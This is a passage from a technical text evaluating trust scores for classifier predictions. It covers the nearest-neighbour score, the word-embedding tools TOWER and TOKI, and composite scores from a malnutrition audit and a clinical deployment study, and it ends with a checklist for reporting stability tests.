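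The nearest-neighbour score is the oldest of the alternatives here. Jiang and colleagues defined it in 2018 for a classifier *h* and an input *x* as

ξ(*h*, *x*) = *d*(*x*, nearest other class) / *d*(*x*, predicted class)

where *d* is the distance from *x* to the closest training example in a class. If the closest example of the predicted class is at a distance of 2 and the closest example of any other class is at 6, the score is 3. If the classifier had chosen that other class instead, the score would be one-third, a warning that the prediction may be wrong. Before measuring, the method can discard a chosen fraction of each class's examples, those in the sparsest regions, because they may be outliers.

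On five small datasets with few features, this score identified correct and incorrect predictions better than the classifier's own confidence did. The advantage shrank as the classifier became more accurate. On image datasets with many features, the advantage was small or absent, and the result for CIFAR-100, a collection of pictures in 100 classes, was essentially negative.

Irrelevant features can weaken the score by diluting distances, as they do in nearest-neighbour classifiers. Ten standard normal columns add about 20 to a typical squared distance. If they added exactly 20 to both squared distances in the example, these would rise from 36 and 4 to 56 and 24, and the score would fall from 3 to about 1.5.

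Jiang and colleagues also proved that, under certain assumptions and with enough data, a high score means that the classifier agrees with the best possible classifier for that kind of data. But a high score can still be misleading if the whole collection has a peculiarity. A post with "Posting" in its header lies close to the atheism posts in the training data partly because they also have "Posting" in their headers, so the header can raise the score for the same bad reason that it leads the classifier to predict "atheism".

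### Judging the words behind a prediction

A person who sees "Posting" in an explanation can tell that it has nothing to do with atheism. Cho, Cousins-Baxter and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Trustworthiness Testing for Machine Learning Classifiers*, tried to automate that judgement with a program called TOWER. It gets influential words from LIME and compares each with the name of the predicted class using *word embeddings*, lists of numbers that are similar for words people use in similar ways. In one set of embeddings, "Post" has a similarity of only 0.054 to "Christianity" and 0.065 to "Atheism". TOWER combines five sets of embeddings and labels the prediction trustworthy, untrustworthy or undefined.

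To choose TOWER's settings without human labels, the team trained about 1,600 classifiers on data with different amounts of noise. They assumed that more noise makes a model less trustworthy and looked for the settings under which TOWER's score fell most. One kind of noise was a planted correlation, an irrelevant sentence added to the end of every text in a class. On the newsgroup data, it lowered the score by 0.10 to 0.47, depending on the type of classifier. Restoring the real headers and footers changed the score much less, from a rise of 0.01 to a fall of 0.13. The score's success in detecting a planted feature was therefore a poor guide to whether it would detect the real headers and footers.

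Members of the team then labelled explanations by hand and judged 21 of 328 predictions (6%) untrustworthy. TOWER flagged 10 of these 21, a detection rate of 48%. It also wrongly flagged roughly 60 of the other predictions, about 20%. Because so few predictions were untrustworthy, these false alarms meant that only 14% of its flags were right. The team had selected the cases partly based on TOWER's output, so the detection rate may be different for ordinary predictions.

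Nguyen Tung and colleagues, several of whom had worked on TOWER, built a successor called TOKI. It allows for indirect relationships. The word "extension" has no obvious connection with "computer", for example, but it is closely related to "file", which does. TOKI works in these steps:

1. Collect the words that influenced the classifier's correct predictions on the training data.
2. Group words with similar embeddings.
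3. Keep the groups that are close to the class name as keywords.
4. For a new prediction, check whether each influential word is closer to a keyword or to one of the rejected words.
5. Call the prediction trustworthy if the words closer to keywords have at least as much total importance as the others.

The researchers compared TOKI's verdicts with human judgements of about 8,000 correct predictions. The table gives the results with LIME as the explainer. The last column can be calculated from the other three.

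| Texts | Untrustworthy by the human standard | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Share of flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts and film reviews | 47 of 358 | 64% | 3% | 79% |
| Posts about mental health | 739 of 1,945 | 78% | 6% | 89% |
| Possible hate speech | 304 of 3,306 | 66% | 4% | 63% |
| Reports of software problems | 45 of 2,232 | 69% | 4% | 28% |
| Texts from six other datasets | 19 of 245 | 74% | 6% | 50% |

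The two rates are similar across rows, but the share of flags that are correct varies widely. For the software reports, only 2% of the predictions were untrustworthy, so nearly three-quarters of the flags were false alarms.

TOKI was more accurate on all five sets than a simple rule that trusts any prediction made with at least 90% confidence. The paper's summary puts TOKI's accuracy gain at 142%, but the detailed results show a gain of at most 46%.

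The human standard also depends on the explainer. For the posts about mental health and hate speech, a prediction counted as trustworthy if people had marked as relevant at least half of the words LIME listed. TOKI started from the same lists, so if LIME had listed the wrong words, both TOKI and the human standard could have been wrong about the model. TOKI would also tend to distrust predictive words that look wrong, like "fit" in reviews of car parts.

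Nguyen Tung and colleagues separate trustworthiness from *robustness*, a model's ability to keep its prediction when someone changes the input in ways that should not matter to a person. A prediction based on good reasons can still change when a synonym replaces an important word, while one based on a shortcut can stay the same through every such replacement, as happened with one of their Amazon reviews. By these definitions, a stability score measures one kind of robustness. TOWER and TOKI are meant to measure trustworthiness, one prediction at a time, and only for correct predictions.

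### Composite scores

Combining several measures into one number to make up for what each may miss can hide which of them is informative. Two scores from 2026 illustrate this.

*A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (Ralinirina, Ralaivao et al., 2026) audits models that predict malnutrition in Madagascar. Its Trust Score is *T* = 0.5*R* + 0.5*F*. *R*, for robustness, measures how little an explanation changes when the researchers add random noise to the input. *F*, for fidelity, is meant to measure whether the features in the explanation drive the model's output. To calculate *F*, the researchers replace the most important features with their average values and compare the new output with the old.

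Two combinations of model and explainer received almost the same total for opposite reasons:

| Model and explainer | *R* | *F* | Trust Score | Trust Score with *F* reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees with SHAP | 0.978 | 0.620 | 0.799 | 0.68 |
| Neural network with LIME | 0.738 | 0.885 | 0.812 | 0.43 |

The last column is there because the paper's interpretation of fidelity contradicts its formula, a problem you can't see from the totals alone. Fidelity (*F*) is 1 minus the relative change in the output. If masking the top features lowers a probability from 0.80 to 0.20, *F* is 0.25, but if masking lowers it only to 0.78, *F* is 0.975. So an explainer scores higher for naming features that hardly matter, although the paper interprets a high score as evidence that they do matter. Reversing *F* puts the boosted trees well ahead.

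The high value of *R* for the boosted trees is also doubtful. For some inputs, SHAP gave every feature an importance of zero, so the team added a tiny constant to make the calculation possible. Two all-zero explanations then become identical and count as perfectly stable. The data are also limited, with 253 records and 30 test cases in the audit. Ralinirina and colleagues acknowledge that a single number loses nuance, and they treat the empty explanations as a fault that an audit should find.

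The second score is meant to decide when a hospital's model may act without human review. Yu, Collaco and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Clinical AI Deployment*, defined it as

*T* = 0.60*C* + 0.24*E* + 0.16*G*

where *C* is the model's confidence in its prediction, adjusted to match how often it is right, *E* is the quality of the written explanation and *G* is its agreement with medical guidelines. (The paper uses *S* for the last of these.) They tested the score on a model that predicts whether a patient will stay in intensive care for more than 72 hours.

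Explanation quality and guideline agreement together have 40% of the weight, but a component can affect the ranking of patients only if it varies from patient to patient. Multiplying each component's weight by its standard deviation shows how much it contributes to the variation in the score.

| Component | Weight | Standard deviation | Weight × standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.60 | 0.113 | 0.068 |
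| Explanation quality | 0.24 | 0.011 | 0.003 |
| Guideline agreement | 0.16 | 0.004 | 0.001 |

The correlation between the total score and confidence alone was 0.999. The combined rule deployed 765 of 1,000 test predictions and sent the other 235 to a person. A rule based only on confidence made the same decision for 99.4% of the predictions. Of the model's 222 errors, 141 passed the combined rule and 140 passed the confidence-only rule. When Yu and colleagues searched for better weights, they got a weight of 1 for confidence and zero for each of the other two components.

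Explanation quality distinguished between models, though not always meaningfully. A small change in how the software filled in missing values raised one neural network's *E* from 0.30 to 0.40 and the share of its predictions that passed from 52.1% to 60.1%.

Including a stability score in a composite score would cause similar trouble. Suppose a hospital averages *S* with accuracy, and its candidate models have accuracies from 0.60 to 0.95 but stability scores from 0.98 to 1.00. The average will rank the models almost entirely by accuracy. On the NIH X-rays, where pneumonia was rare, the classifier that always answers "no pneumonia" would average 0.99.

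Yu and colleagues recommend choosing a confidence threshold to meet an *error budget*, the highest error rate the hospital will accept among predictions that nobody reviews. They use labelled cases to find a threshold that keeps the error rate within the budget with 95% probability. For the intensive-care model with a 20% budget, this threshold let through only 15% of predictions on average, whereas the original rule let through 77% with no guarantee on the error rate. The guarantee holds only if new patients resemble the labelled ones, so it would not cover a move to a hospital with different scanner marks. A similar guarantee for a threshold on *S* would require a collection of models whose reliance on spurious features is already known.

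### What a report of a stability score must state

Until such a collection exists, readers have to judge each score from the details of the test. A usable report states:

- The features added, with an example, their number, length and position, and confirmation that they reached the model.
- How the tester chose them, including the random source, the reason for thinking that they carry no information about the label, and whether the developers knew about them in advance.
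- The design, including whether the tester retrained the model, the number of draws for each input, and the rule and cut-off for counting a flip.
- The number of inputs, *n*, where they came from and a confidence interval for the score.
- The model's accuracy for each class, on held-out data and on data from another source. *When Benchmarks Mislead* (2026), a study of fake-news and sarcasm detectors, recommends both kinds of data, plus a check that text length does not account for much of the accuracy. If accuracy is low, the errors may have little to do with shortcuts. *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (2026) found that weak classifiers often failed because they had learned too little or confused similar classes.
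- The controls, such as repeated runs without the addition, other random seeds after retraining and neutral text of the same length. If the tester also examined a suspected feature, the report needs results for inputs without it, which Ravuru and Srivastava use as a comparison.
- The features not tested, especially any in the original data that someone already suspects.

Such a report for a spam filter might read as follows. The tester took 1,000 messages that each contained a web address and replaced the address once with random characters in the same format, chosen after training ended. The filter gave 960 messages the same label as before, a score of 0.96 with a 95% interval from 0.948 to 0.972. Two labels changed when the tester ran the unaltered messages again, and 12 changed when a real address from ordinary mail replaced the original. The filter's accuracy was 97% on held-out mail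 and 88% on another company's mail. The tester did not vary senders' names, signatures or headers.
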